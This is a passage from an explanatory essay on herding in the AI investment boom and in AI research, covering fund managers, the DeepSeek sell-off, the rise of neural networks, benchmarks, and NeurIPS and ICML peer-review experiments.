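Since able managers see the same thing, disagreement suggests that at least one of the two isn't able. The second manager would therefore gain little reputation by staying out of a failure but would ruin his reputation by staying out of a success, so he buys. With clients who think this way, he would buy even if he thought the shares had only a 13% chance of success. Clients who understand his position learn nothing from his purchase, and neither does anyone else.

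The result depends on able managers making the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, the second manager's average would be 45% whichever he chose, and he would have no reason to copy. Professional investors tend to read the same research and meet the same executives, so the assumption seems fair for them.

Fund managers today are in a similar position. In a Bank of America survey in November 2025, which Goswami cites, more than half of fund managers thought AI shares were already in a bubble. A manager with that opinion still has to decide when to sell. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, warned of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, but technology shares kept rising until March 2000. A manager who sold on the warning would have spent more than three years explaining to clients why rivals were doing better. Clients often compare a fund with an index of the whole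 market, and by March 2026 the 30 largest companies made up 56% of the main US index, the S&P 500. A fund that avoids big technology firms therefore looks very different from the index.

Reputation isn't the only reason to hold shares one thinks are overpriced, since someone investing her own money might also hope to sell before the price falls. Ma (2026), in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?*, describes many on Wall Street as expecting the boom to end and wondering how long to stay in. Scharfstein and Stein's model would apply best to managers who sell AI shares from their personal accounts while keeping them in their funds, but the survey didn't cover that.

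### Why prices should stop a cascade

In the simple model of a cascade, the cost of adopting stays the same however many people have already adopted. Buying shares, however, pushes up their price. *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) showed that this price rise can be enough to prevent a cascade.

Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and each trader has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A dealer sets the price at the expected value implied by all the trades so far, starting at 0.50. Ann has a good signal and buys, so the dealer raises the price to 0.70. Bob also buys, and it rises to 0.845. Carol has a bad signal. In the simple model she would follow Ann and Bob anyway, but here she would be paying 0.845 for a share she values at 0.70, so she sells. With a good signal she would value it at 0.927 and buy.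 Either way, her trade reveals her signal, and the dealer can include it in the next price.

Avery and Zemsky also include people who trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, so each trade moves the price less in their model than it does here. They found that traders can still herd if they know, and the dealer doesn't, that something has happened to the company, because the dealer then adjusts the price too slowly. This need not distort prices much, but serious mispricing can arise if the market is also unsure how well informed the traders are. A run of purchases by poorly informed people following one another can then look like a run of purchases by experts. That seems a plausible danger with a new technology, when few people know whose judgment of it is good.

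Prices protect less against herding in private funding rounds, in which a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic sells new shares to chosen investors. On the stock market, a sceptic can sell short by borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less. This selling pushes the price down. In a private round, a sceptic can only decline to invest, usually without anyone hearing of it. Existing shareholders often can't sell freely either. A high price can still put off doubtful buyers, but their doubts may not affect it if enough enthusiasts are willing to pay.

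Suppose ten funds estimate what a lab is worth, with independent errors of typically 20%. If their estimates are unbiased, the highest will be about 31% too high on average. A careful bidder allows for this, but one who is afraid of missing the deal may not. Later investors who treat the price as the whole market's judgment will start from an estimate that is too high, and if they add their own optimism, the error can grow in the next round.

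Headline valuations have other weaknesses as evidence. Peterson (2026) notes in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* that new investors often get preferred shares, which may carry protections that ordinary shares lack. Multiplying the price of preferred shares by the total number of shares can overstate the company's value. Some investors also sell computing power to the lab they invest in, so they can profit even if their shares do badly.

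The labs' valuations don't necessarily come from a cascade. OpenAI's rose from $300 billion in March 2025 to $852 billion a year later, and Anthropic's from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. Their sales also grew quickly over the same period, and later investors could see that for themselves.

### What happened after DeepSeek's release

A cascade rests on little evidence, so a modest piece of public news should be able to break it. DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 was something like a test of this. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, and DeepSeek had said in December that the final training run for R1's base model cost only about $5.6 million. If good models were that cheap, the world might need fewer chips than investors had assumed.

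On Monday 27 January, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its market value. The fall of almost $600 billion was the largest one-day loss by any company up to then. The chip maker Broadcom fell by 17%, and Vistra, a power company whose shares had risen on hopes that it would supply data centres, fell by 28%. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell by 3.1% and the S&P 500 by 1.5%. But Apple rose by 3.2% and Meta by 1.9%.

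The timing of the sell-off looks like herding. DeepSeek's cost figure had been public for a month and its R1 model for a week. Over the weekend, DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart and dominated the news. Some investors may have sold on Monday because they had only just noticed DeepSeek, and others because they expected everyone else to sell.

The size of the fall is weaker evidence of herding, because shares whose value depends on one big uncertainty can move a long way on moderate evidence. Suppose a chip maker's shares will be worth $130 if demand for computing stays high and $50 if it doesn't, and investors put the chance of high demand at 62.5%. The shares should then cost $100. Now bad news arrives that is as reliable as a private signal in the simple model, which is right seven times in ten. By Bayes' rule, the chance of high demand falls to 41.7% and the price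 falls 17%, to about $83, although nobody has copied anyone.

The differences in how companies' shares moved also suggest that investors were thinking about who would benefit. Cheap AI is bad for firms that sell chips and electricity to data centres, but it could help companies such as Meta that mainly use AI in their own products. If investors had simply lost faith in AI, Meta's shares should have fallen too.

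Nvidia regained 8.9% the next day. Its shares fell again in the spring, when new US tariffs hit the whole market, but reached a new record in June. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company to be worth $5 trillion. The large technology companies spent 69% more in 2025 than in 2024.

A shock like this makes people use their own signals again, so a crowd that returns to its earlier choice has more evidence behind it. The recovery is therefore stronger evidence for the boom than another few months of rising prices without a scare would have been. It is weaker evidence in the case of the spending companies, because a firm in a race has reason to carry on even if the news has made it less confident.

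### Revenue against debt in autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026, optimists could point to sales. Anthropic's annual run rate (its recent sales scaled up to a full year) was above $5 billion in August 2025, $14 billion in February 2026 and above $47 billion in May. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) says that Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon reported strong demand for AI at the end of October, alongside their enormous spending. Sales are better evidence than share prices or funding rounds, since most customers pay for a tool because it is useful, not because they expect its price to rise.

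Pessimists ask whether sales can grow fast enough. Peterson calculated how much annual revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need in ten years to justify their spring 2026 valuations. If investors require a return of 15% a year and a quarter of revenue eventually becomes spare cash, OpenAI needs $1.32 trillion and Anthropic $1.47 trillion. If they require 10% and 40% of revenue becomes spare cash, the figures are $347 billion and $386 billion. OpenAI's sales would have to grow by 49% a year for a decade in the first case and 31% in the second. Reasonable investors could disagree about which assumptions to use, so we can't conclude from the valuations alone that anyone has stopped thinking for themselves.

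According to Ma, the consultancy Gartner estimated in October that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return.

Debt makes a disappointment more dangerous. In January, the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) judged the risks to financial stability moderate, but expected AI firms to rely more on borrowing and less on their own cash. By October, bond yields were at their highest in more than 20 years and the US central bank was raising interest rates. Shares in CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out AI chips, tumbled, and the cost of insuring its debt against default jumped. CoreWeave's chief executive replied that the company's backlog of orders would more than cover its debts. AI labs have also made long commitments. Peterson cites a Reuters report that Anthropic owes at least $518 billion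 for infrastructure over about a decade, and must pay roughly 80% of it whether or not it uses the capacity.

Investors were also worried about circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. In September 2025, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to buy millions of Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's finance chief said that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia", according to Goswami. AMD, another chip maker, gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million of its shares as part of a separate chip deal.

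Such deals can make one decision look like several. An outsider who sees a famous company invest in a lab, the lab's valuation rise and the supplier's sales grow may count three separate signs of confidence. The supplier's investment can also be a weaker sign than an ordinary investor's. Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for shares in a lab, which spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. If the chip maker couldn't have sold those chips to anyone else, the shares effectively cost it $3 billion, so it could gain even if it thought the shares were worth only $4 billion. When chips are scarce and other buyers are waiting, the shares cost the full $10 billion, and the investment is a stronger sign of confidence.

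Suppliers in other industries also finance their customers, as Boeing does with aircraft, and the practice isn't necessarily deceptive. It also accounts for only part of the money. Goswami cites Goldman Sachs estimates that circular deals could make up as much as 15% of Nvidia's revenue by 2027. Outsiders need to know how much the labs' own customers are paying, but companies often disclose too little about the terms of the deals to tell.

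Some investors dismissed the latest warnings because earlier ones had not come true. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist whom Ma quotes, said that people had treated every sign of weakness in the past three years as the end of the boom, but the market had gone on to reach new highs. That record is only weak evidence against a bubble. If a bubble has a 20% chance of bursting in any year, it will survive three years about half the time. Three years of survival therefore only about doubles the odds that there was never a bubble.

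*Financing the AI boom* also pointed out that share prices had run far ahead of what the debt markets implied. This gap could exist even if shareholders and lenders held the same opinion of the companies' prospects. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of becoming ten times as valuable, a 50% chance of staying as it is and a 30% chance of going bankrupt. Its shares are a bargain, worth on average 2.5 times their price, but a loan to it at ordinary interest rates is a terrible deal. Because lenders don't share in the gains, they have less reason than shareholders to follow a crowd, and the interest they demand gives outsiders a second estimate of how likely the boom is to fail.

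## Do AI researchers crowd into the same topics?

Researchers decide which ideas get tested with the money that investors and labs allocate. Banerjee hoped that his model of herding would help explain why academics flock to a "hot" topic. AI research is a well-documented example. For years, most of the field neglected the method that almost all of it now uses.

That method is the neural network, a program made of many simple connected units that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. In 2011 most researchers in machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, preferred other methods.

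### What the neglect rested on

Neural networks fell out of favour twice. Around 1970, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the single-layer networks of the time could not compute some quantities unless every unit was connected to every input. Networks with more layers could avoid this limit, but researchers thought they required too much computation, according to *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022). Interest returned in the 1980s with backpropagation, a procedure that traces a network's error back through its layers to work out how to change each connection. By the early 2000s most of the field had moved on again, often to support vector machines, which separate categories by finding the widest possible gap between them.

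For *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Koch and Peterson interviewed people who had worked in the field. They trace the second decline of neural networks to practical problems. Training could settle on a poor solution, so a network needed a lot of adjustment and several attempts. Training was also slow on ordinary processors, and special chips cost too much. Support vector machines also came with mathematical guarantees that neural networks lacked.

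Much of the agreement therefore rested on shared evidence. Someone who trained a large network in 2003 would probably have been disappointed by the results, even without knowing what colleagues thought. But researchers also faced social pressure. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma" around the method. Pat Langley, who edited the first machine learning journal, told Koch and Peterson that the field was prone to fashions that depended partly on hype.

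Everyone's computers were too slow, so the shared evidence was flawed in a way that independent thinking could not have fixed. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this a "hardware lottery". In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) summarise her argument that researchers adopt an idea partly because the available hardware, software and data happen to suit it. Most of the key concepts in deep learning date from the 1950s to the 1980s, and they became practical thanks to graphics processors, chips that companies had developed for video games.

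Suppose ten groups each try a neural network on the slow computers of 2003, where a trial fails 90% of the time if the method is good and 99% of the time if it is useless. Ten failures should then lower the odds that the method is good by a factor of only 2.6. But if the groups assume that a good method would fail just 40% of the time, they will lower the odds by a factor of about 8,600. All ten would wrongly be almost certain that the method is useless, although none had copied another.

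The same thing may be happening to methods researchers neglect now. Fishman and Hancox-Li mention spiking neural networks, whose units respond only when their inputs change, as brain cells do. These networks use much less energy, and researchers have known about them since the 1990s, but they are hard to run on standard chips. Their unpopularity is weak evidence of how well they would do on chips designed for them.

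### Why one result changed so many minds

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet entered the ImageNet competition, in which programs identified objects in photographs. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points below any competitor's. According to Koch and Peterson, its design was almost the same as that of a network Yann LeCun built in 1989. But AlexNet ran on graphics processors, so its makers could give it 60 million adjustable connections instead of 10,000, and ImageNet supplied 1.3 million labelled images to train it on. Research on neural networks took off in 2013.

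Andrew Ng and his students showed in 2007 that graphics processors made training much faster, and other groups used them for deep networks before AlexNet, but these results didn't move the field. The old consensus was therefore harder to break than a textbook cascade, which much smaller news than AlexNet can end. Researchers may have had real evidence for the consensus, or they may have counted one another's doubts as evidence, as Eyster and Rabin's naive followers do.

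AlexNet persuaded people quickly because they didn't have to rely on anyone's opinion. Researchers knew the test, all the entrants had faced the same images, and AlexNet's lead was too wide to be luck. It also overcame the main objection, since it had trained in a reasonable time on chips anyone could buy. Wilson thinks that without such benchmarks (standard tests on which researchers compare their programs), the field might have taken many more years to embrace deep learning, or never done so.

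### Research waves

Career incentives can also lead researchers to leave an idea untested, even without stigma or copying. In *Research Waves*, Baccara, Levy and Razin (2024) model scientists who choose between two fields, A and B. Each field may or may not be viable, and everyone initially thinks A is more likely to be. A scientist can wait or permanently join one field. After joining, her reward at any moment is proportional to how likely her profession thinks it is that her field is viable, because that opinion affects her promotion and pay. News about a field arrives faster when more people work in it, and the first piece of news settles whether the field is viable.

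Nobody in this model has a private signal, so there can be no information cascade. The scientists also don't care how many colleagues they have. A scientist's best guess about her profession's future opinion is its present opinion, so if she joins a field now, she chooses the one that currently looks better.

The outcome depends on the kind of news that research can bring. In the table, A starts with an assumed 60% chance of being viable and B with 50%. Nobody works in B, so its estimate stays at 50%. If there is news to find about A, researchers have a 30% chance of finding it each year.

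| Years without news | A, if research can only bring bad news | A, if research can only bring good news | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 68% | 51% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 42% | 50% |
| 3 | 81% | 34% | 50% |

When research can only reveal a fatal flaw, a lack of news is encouraging. Baccara and colleagues give the example of a drug in trials, which regulators will approve unless its side effects are too severe. Each year without bad news makes topic A look better while topic B's prospects look the same, so unless bad news arrives early, every scientist joins A and nobody explores B. Scientists join A slowly at first, then faster.

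When the only news research can bring is a breakthrough, scientists grow more pessimistic the longer they go without one. A group of them enters A at once, and if no breakthrough comes, A eventually looks worse than B. The scientists who haven't yet committed wait for a while, since A may still succeed, and then some of them enter B. This second group is never larger than the first, and some scientists may wait forever. B is more likely to be tried when there are more scientists and when their work produces news faster. Baccara and colleagues give neural networks as an example of a field that depends on breakthroughs, because Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, kept believing in them long after his discipline had written them off.

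Baccara and colleagues also add common academic incentives to the model. If early entrants collect extra citations, the bad-news wave speeds up, and scientists in the good-news case become less likely to explore both fields. A tenure deadline also speeds up the bad-news wave. In the good-news case, a deadline can help if people are patient, because it forces them to pick a field when they would otherwise all have waited, but it harms diversity if they are impatient. Grants can move the whole crowd from A to B in the bad-news case but can never split it. In the good-news case, well-designed grants can get both fields explored.

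The dominant strategy in AI now is scaling, which means improving neural networks by making them larger and training them on more data. It resembles the bad-news case in one respect, because each time a larger model works better than the last, scaling has passed a test it could have failed. Confidence in scaling therefore grows, while opinion of the untested alternatives stays about the same.

### Who switched, and what they gained

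Unlike the scientists in the model, real ones can change fields. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, studied 5,359 researchers who had published at least once between 2003 and 2012 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They tracked the researchers' papers there from 2003 to 2022. For each year, they used software to score how similar the titles and abstracts of a researcher's new papers were to those of her earlier ones, from 0 to 100. This score, which they call persistence, averaged about 41. Applying deep learning to a problem she had previously tackled in another way would lower a researcher's score.

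The study compared each researcher with herself in other years, adjusting for her collaborators and previous results. After 2012, researchers published about 0.28 more papers a year when their work was ten points closer to their past work, but those papers ranked 1.8 percentiles lower in citations among papers from the same conference and year. Before 2013, staying close to past work had no clear link with citations. The citation gap stayed near zero until 2015 and reached about 2.8 percentiles by 2022.

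Prolific researchers changed topics least, and each extra paper in one year was associated with a persistence score about three points higher the next year. Researchers in larger teams, and in teams that had often worked together, also stayed closer to their old topics. Most researchers changed topics only partly, with 60% of yearly scores after 2012 falling between 25 and 50.

Bao and colleagues don't claim that switching caused the extra citations. They matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013. The more persistent researchers published 0.84 more papers a year than their matches, but the gap in citations shrank to about one percentile, which could be chance. The score measures how far researchers moved from their own past work, whatever the new subject. A neural network specialist who carried on as before counted as persistent, while someone who left deep learning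 for another subject counted as having moved.

Even if switching did cause the extra citations, that would show what the field rewarded, not that anyone chose the new direction on evidence. Citations come from the same crowd whose judgment is in question. If everyone had rushed to a worthless method, papers about it would still have cited one another, and early movers would have done well. Bao and colleagues found that topic popularity accounted for about a fifth of persistent researchers' citation penalty. These researchers still received fewer citations than others writing on the same topic in the same year, but that comparison also relies on the crowd's opinion. Tests such as ImageNet are better evidence for deep learning because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of it.

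The results also suggest why a field may be slow to change direction. Staying with a topic was associated with more papers, and switching with more citations, so researchers have a reason to stay if their university counts papers and to switch if it counts citations. The most prolific researchers had the most output to lose, which would help explain why they were slow to switch even if they found the evidence for deep learning convincing.

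### Many topics, few methods

Whether AI research has narrowed depends on what one counts, and Klinger and colleagues counted topics. They collected 1.84 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020 and picked out those about AI, 94% of which dated from after 2012. A program then sorted the papers into more than 500 usable topics, based on which words tended to appear together.

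One of their measures of diversity sums the squares of the topics' shares of papers. If ten topics each have 10% of the papers, the sum is 0.1. If one topic has 55% and the other nine have 5% each, the sum is 0.325. Dividing 1 by the sum gives ten topics in the first case and about three in the second. This is similar to how the effective number of opinions discounts people who agree for the same reason. Another measure also accounts for how different the topics are, based on how rarely they appear in the same paper.

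On both measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising from 2017. It then fell in some of the checks that Klinger and colleagues ran with other methods. The deep learning boom therefore coincided with a wider range of topics at first.

Koch and Peterson looked at methods instead, estimating how many papers appeared on each one from 1993 to 2018. Before 2012, several families of methods took turns being popular. After 2013, the number of papers on neural networks grew rapidly while the number on other methods stayed roughly level, so the other methods' share of the field fell sharply. Both results can be true, because researchers can apply one method to hundreds of topics.

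Fishman and Hancox-Li describe a second narrowing after deep learning pushed other methods aside. Vision and language researchers had used different kinds of neural network until both groups adopted the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 for translating text. By 2022 transformers held the top five places on the main ImageNet ranking. Bao and colleagues found that conferences also converged. Between 2013 and 2022, the topics at NeurIPS and ICML moved steadily closer to those at ICLR, a conference that LeCun and others founded in 2013 for deep learning.

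Companies are part of the explanation. They accounted for about 10% of contributions to AI papers in the data of Klinger and colleagues, ten times their share in other subjects. In samples of equal size, papers with a company author covered a narrower range of topics on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, advertising and computer hardware, and universities did relatively more on health and ethics. But MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the institutions with the narrowest range of topics, along with Google and Microsoft.

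Klinger and colleagues also found that individual organisations' research was, if anything, becoming slightly more diverse over time, although the field as a whole was not. They suggest that many organisations may be taking up the same topics, or that organisations with a narrower focus may account for a growing share of research. If the first explanation is right, a university could study a wide range of topics and still add little to the variety of the field.

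Researchers outside AI are also concentrating on deep learning. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that the number of papers using deep learning has grown faster than total output in all four broad areas of science since 2015, while papers using logistic or linear regression, both older statistical methods, have stagnated or lost ground.

### How benchmarks can unsettle a crowd and then form one

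Koch and Peterson blame much of the concentration on benchmarks. In 1985 a manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed giving grants to whichever team's program transcribed unseen speech most accurately, as long as all teams shared their methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program narrowly beat a rule-based one, to everyone's surprise. The next year it won decisively against more teams. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", so the public test overturned expert opinion 25 years before AlexNet.

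Public benchmarks protect researchers against cascades by letting them learn from results instead of guessing what others know. But they can also discourage researchers from trying anything new. As benchmark records became an informal requirement for acceptance at the main conferences, the safest way to publish was to slightly improve the current best method. A researcher with a promising but immature alternative method would have to beat one that thousands of people had already refined.

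The choice of measure also affects which methods look best. Papers once commonly included a learning curve, a graph of how accuracy improves as a program sees more examples. Suppose one method reaches 80% accuracy with a thousand examples and 85% with a million, while another reaches 60% and then 95%. A learning curve would show that the first is better with a thousand examples and the second with a million, but a table of best scores would show only the second method winning. Koch and Peterson say that such tables have largely replaced learning curves, which favours methods that need enormous amounts of data. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes benchmarks and large networks as reinforcing each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, at which large networks excel, and because large networks are hard to understand, reviewers find it harder to judge them in any other way.

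If the whole field relies on the same tests, a flaw in one misleads everyone at once. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of such flaws, including test questions that leak into training data and developers who game the results. In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that conference reviewers treat large models and elaborate methods as signs of serious work, so researchers with modest budgets struggle to publish simple ideas, but does not measure how often this happens.

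### When crowding pays

Crowding can make sense when a method works. Improvements to transformers help everyone who uses them, and Fishman and Hancox-Li note that vision researchers can now follow papers about language without special training. Koch and Peterson, who call the field a monoculture, also say it progressed fastest after it let funders and companies set its goals. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

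The two sides clashed in public in 2017, when Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted an award at NeurIPS and compared deep learning to alchemy, because nobody could explain why it worked. LeCun replied that sticking to methods one can analyse, while ignoring others that work better, is like looking for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there. His reply is a good defence of using neural networks but a weaker one of ignoring everything else, since neural networks were the neglected method before 2012.

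A field needs only a few people to test an alternative to its leading method properly. If an idea is sound and each researcher who works on it has a 10% chance of showing this, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19% with two researchers, 88% with twenty, and 98.5% with forty. Forty people are less than 1% of a field of ten thousand. Koch and Peterson found that the amount of work on rival methods stayed roughly level after 2013, so the collapse in those methods' share of research may exaggerate the loss.

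This argument is weaker if a fair trial has become expensive. François Chollet, a deep learning researcher who worked at Google, told Koch and Peterson that the largest training runs had gone from $1 million to $100 million. Twenty academics can't test an idea if its benefits appear only in runs that expensive. Companies could, but no single company captures the full benefit of keeping alternatives open. Klinger and colleagues cite an economic model by Daron Acemoglu in which researchers therefore work on the dominant technology even when society would gain from preserving an alternative. An alternative that needs large-scale trials today may be in the same position as neural networks in 2003.

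Chollet also thought that returns to scale had been shrinking for years, and guessed that training runs costing billions might make models 20% better. Large neural networks have since improved much faster than that, including through 2025 and 2026, and have now solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Betting on them was therefore a good choice, even for those who did so by copying others.

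The results are less clear about scale alone, because reasoning models such as o1 also owed their gains to reinforcement learning. Chollet had said that the field would eventually have to explore new things, and it did, but these ran on the same networks and chips. We also can't tell from the results how a different approach would have done with the same money. In Baccara and colleagues' model, neglecting B does no harm once A has succeeded, because viable fields are equally valuable. In reality, B might have been cheaper, safer or easier to understand.

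Many AI researchers seem to doubt the field's dominant strategy. AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, devoted a chapter of its report on the future of the field to the diversity of approaches. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), 24 experienced researchers prepared the AAAI report between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and surveyed 475 others. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. About a third of respondents answered questions on embodied AI, which holds that intelligence requires a body interacting with the world, and 75% of them agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research.

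Researchers can doubt that scaling will lead to general intelligence and still work on large models, because the work is useful and conferences reward it. The people surveyed were mostly academics, few of whom can train the largest models, and they answered before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026. But an outsider judging only by published papers would probably have thought support for scaling was much broader than it was.

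## Do conferences and social media spread judgment or noise?

Nobody can read more than a small part of what AI researchers publish, so readers rely on other people to choose for them. arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Spending one minute on each of the September 2026 papers would have taken 673 of the month's 720 hours. These totals include physics, mathematics and many other subjects, but submissions to the AI category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, according to a blog post by Avasthi (2026).

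On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, as a stopgap. Until recently, the work of writing a paper limited how many anyone could submit, but AI tools have largely removed that limit. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up much of the volunteer moderators' time (Gault, 2026). Avasthi objects that the cap makes the amount of science on record depend on how many hours moderators can spare.

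Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so daily submissions rose by only about 1%. One month of data isn't enough to tell whether the cap slowed growth, and teams can get around the cap by taking turns to submit.

The growing number of papers has also made it harder to tell how much researchers believe in their ideas. When a paper took months to write, its existence showed that somebody thought the idea was worth that much work. Readers now have more reason to look at whether a conference accepted a paper, whether a well-known account shared it and how often others have cited it. Each of these may reflect the judgment of people who read the paper carefully, but may also reflect luck or copying.

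### Two committees, same papers

The NeurIPS conference has twice measured how much acceptance depends on luck. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They didn't tell the committees that a paper had a duplicate, and they asked its authors to answer each set of reviews separately and keep the experiment secret. The table combines figures from *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

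| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions if committees had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

The committees did better than chance, but if NeurIPS had run its reviewing again with different people, about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed. In the 2021 figures, 118 papers that were withdrawn by their authors after the first reviews count as agreement. Without them, the share of split decisions rises to 26.6%. But many papers were close calls, and the share falls to 16% if a split doesn't count when one committee had marked its decision as one that could go the other way.

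These results allow a rough estimate of how well acceptance indicates a paper's quality. If a quarter of submissions are good and the two committees make their mistakes independently, each committee would have to accept about 65% of the good papers and 8.5% of the others to produce the 2021 results. Of 1,000 submissions, it would accept 163 good papers and 64 others. An acceptance would raise the chance that a paper is good from 25% to 72%, and acceptance by both committees would raise it to 95%. A rejection would lower it from 25% to 11%.

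So an acceptance is evidence of quality if the assumptions hold. But if reviewers share a bias, such as a taste for elaborate methods, the two committees would agree more often than their judgment of quality alone would produce, and an acceptance would be weaker evidence.

Resubmission also makes acceptance a weaker sign of quality. Suppose researchers send every rejected paper, unchanged, to up to three more conferences with the same standards. About 99% of the good papers would get in somewhere, but so would 30% of the others, and only 52% of the accepted papers would be good. NeurIPS keeps the reviews of rejected papers private unless the authors release them. This protects a paper from a cascade of rejections, but it also prevents readers from telling a paper accepted at the first attempt from one accepted at the fourth.

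Choosing a paper for a talk or a "spotlight" may draw many more readers to it, but in 2021 papers with these honours were barely more likely than other accepted papers to get past a second committee. Of the duplicated papers, one committee picked 29 for an honour and the other picked 25, and they agreed on only three. Of these 54 choices, 26 (48%) were rejected outright by the other committee, compared with 51% of papers accepted without an honour. Beygelzimer and colleagues also found that making the conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary.

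### Why reviewers disagree

Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, a part for the reviewer's general harshness, and a part for the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed general harshness, the shared and personal parts were almost equal, so about half of the remaining variation in scores depended on who happened to read the paper.

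More careful reviewing might not remove this disagreement. The 2021 chairs also asked authors to rank their own papers, and co-authors, who knew the work far better than any reviewer could, disagreed on the relative merits of their joint papers about a third of the time. Researchers may want different things from a paper, such as a surprising idea or a dependable result, in which case no single ranking would satisfy them all.

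Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared the papers' review scores with their citations. Among 414 accepted papers, the two had no significant correlation (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to other outlets, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. However, the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to see, and citations partly reflect the crowd's attention.

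Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that ranked papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and choose badly, so agreement is not a good aim in itself. This matters for proposals to use AI reviewers. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models disagreed less than the human committees did at NeurIPS, especially when the models came from the same family. That may mean only that related models share biases. Disagreement between human committees at least gives an unusual paper another chance.

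*The Review Lottery* (2026) tries to measure the noise without sending papers to two committees, by simulating pairs of committees from the ICLR conference's 2017 to 2025 records. It checks the method against the two NeurIPS experiments, and in the closest comparison the simulated disagreement matches the 23% that NeurIPS found in 2021. If the method holds up, conferences could use it to track the value of an acceptance every year. A simulation can't replace the experiments entirely, though, because reviewers of the same paper read and discuss one another's reviews, which may be partly why their scores agree.

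### Does the first person to speak sway the others?

Discussion among peer reviewers could turn one reviewer's opinion into everyone's. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested this at the 2020 ICML conference in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*. At ICML, reviewers first write their reviews separately. After the authors reply, the reviewers read one another's reviews and discuss the paper, and area chairs (senior reviewers) help make the final decision.

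The researchers chose 1,544 papers that looked borderline and whose reviewers had given different scores, and divided them at random. For 755 papers they asked the reviewer with the highest score to open the discussion, and for 789 they asked the one with the lowest. These reviewers had two days before the others learned that the discussion was open. Without random assignment, comparing discussions opened by supporters with those opened by critics would prove little, because a reviewer who volunteers to go first may be the most energetic in the group and might have dominated the discussion anyway.

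Inviting only one side could have changed who took part as well as who spoke first, so the researchers later asked the reviewer at the other extreme to contribute too. Participation was similar in both groups, so they differed mainly in speaking order. If the other reviewers moved towards the opener's view, papers with a supportive opener should have had a higher acceptance rate.

The requests changed who spoke first. When a supporter was asked to open, the most positive reviewer opened 53% of discussions, and the opener's own score averaged 4.03 on a scale from 1 to 6. When a critic was asked to open, those figures were 9% and 2.76. Yet the conference accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second. Herding would produce the opposite pattern, but the gap could easily be chance (p = 0.12).

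The 95% confidence interval for the effect of asking a supporter instead of a critic to open the discussion runs from 8 points fewer acceptances to 1 point more. The requests switched the opener from one extreme to the other in only about 44% of discussions, so the effect of who actually opens could be a little over twice as large. Even then, the data are consistent with an advantage of at most two or three points from having a supporter go first.

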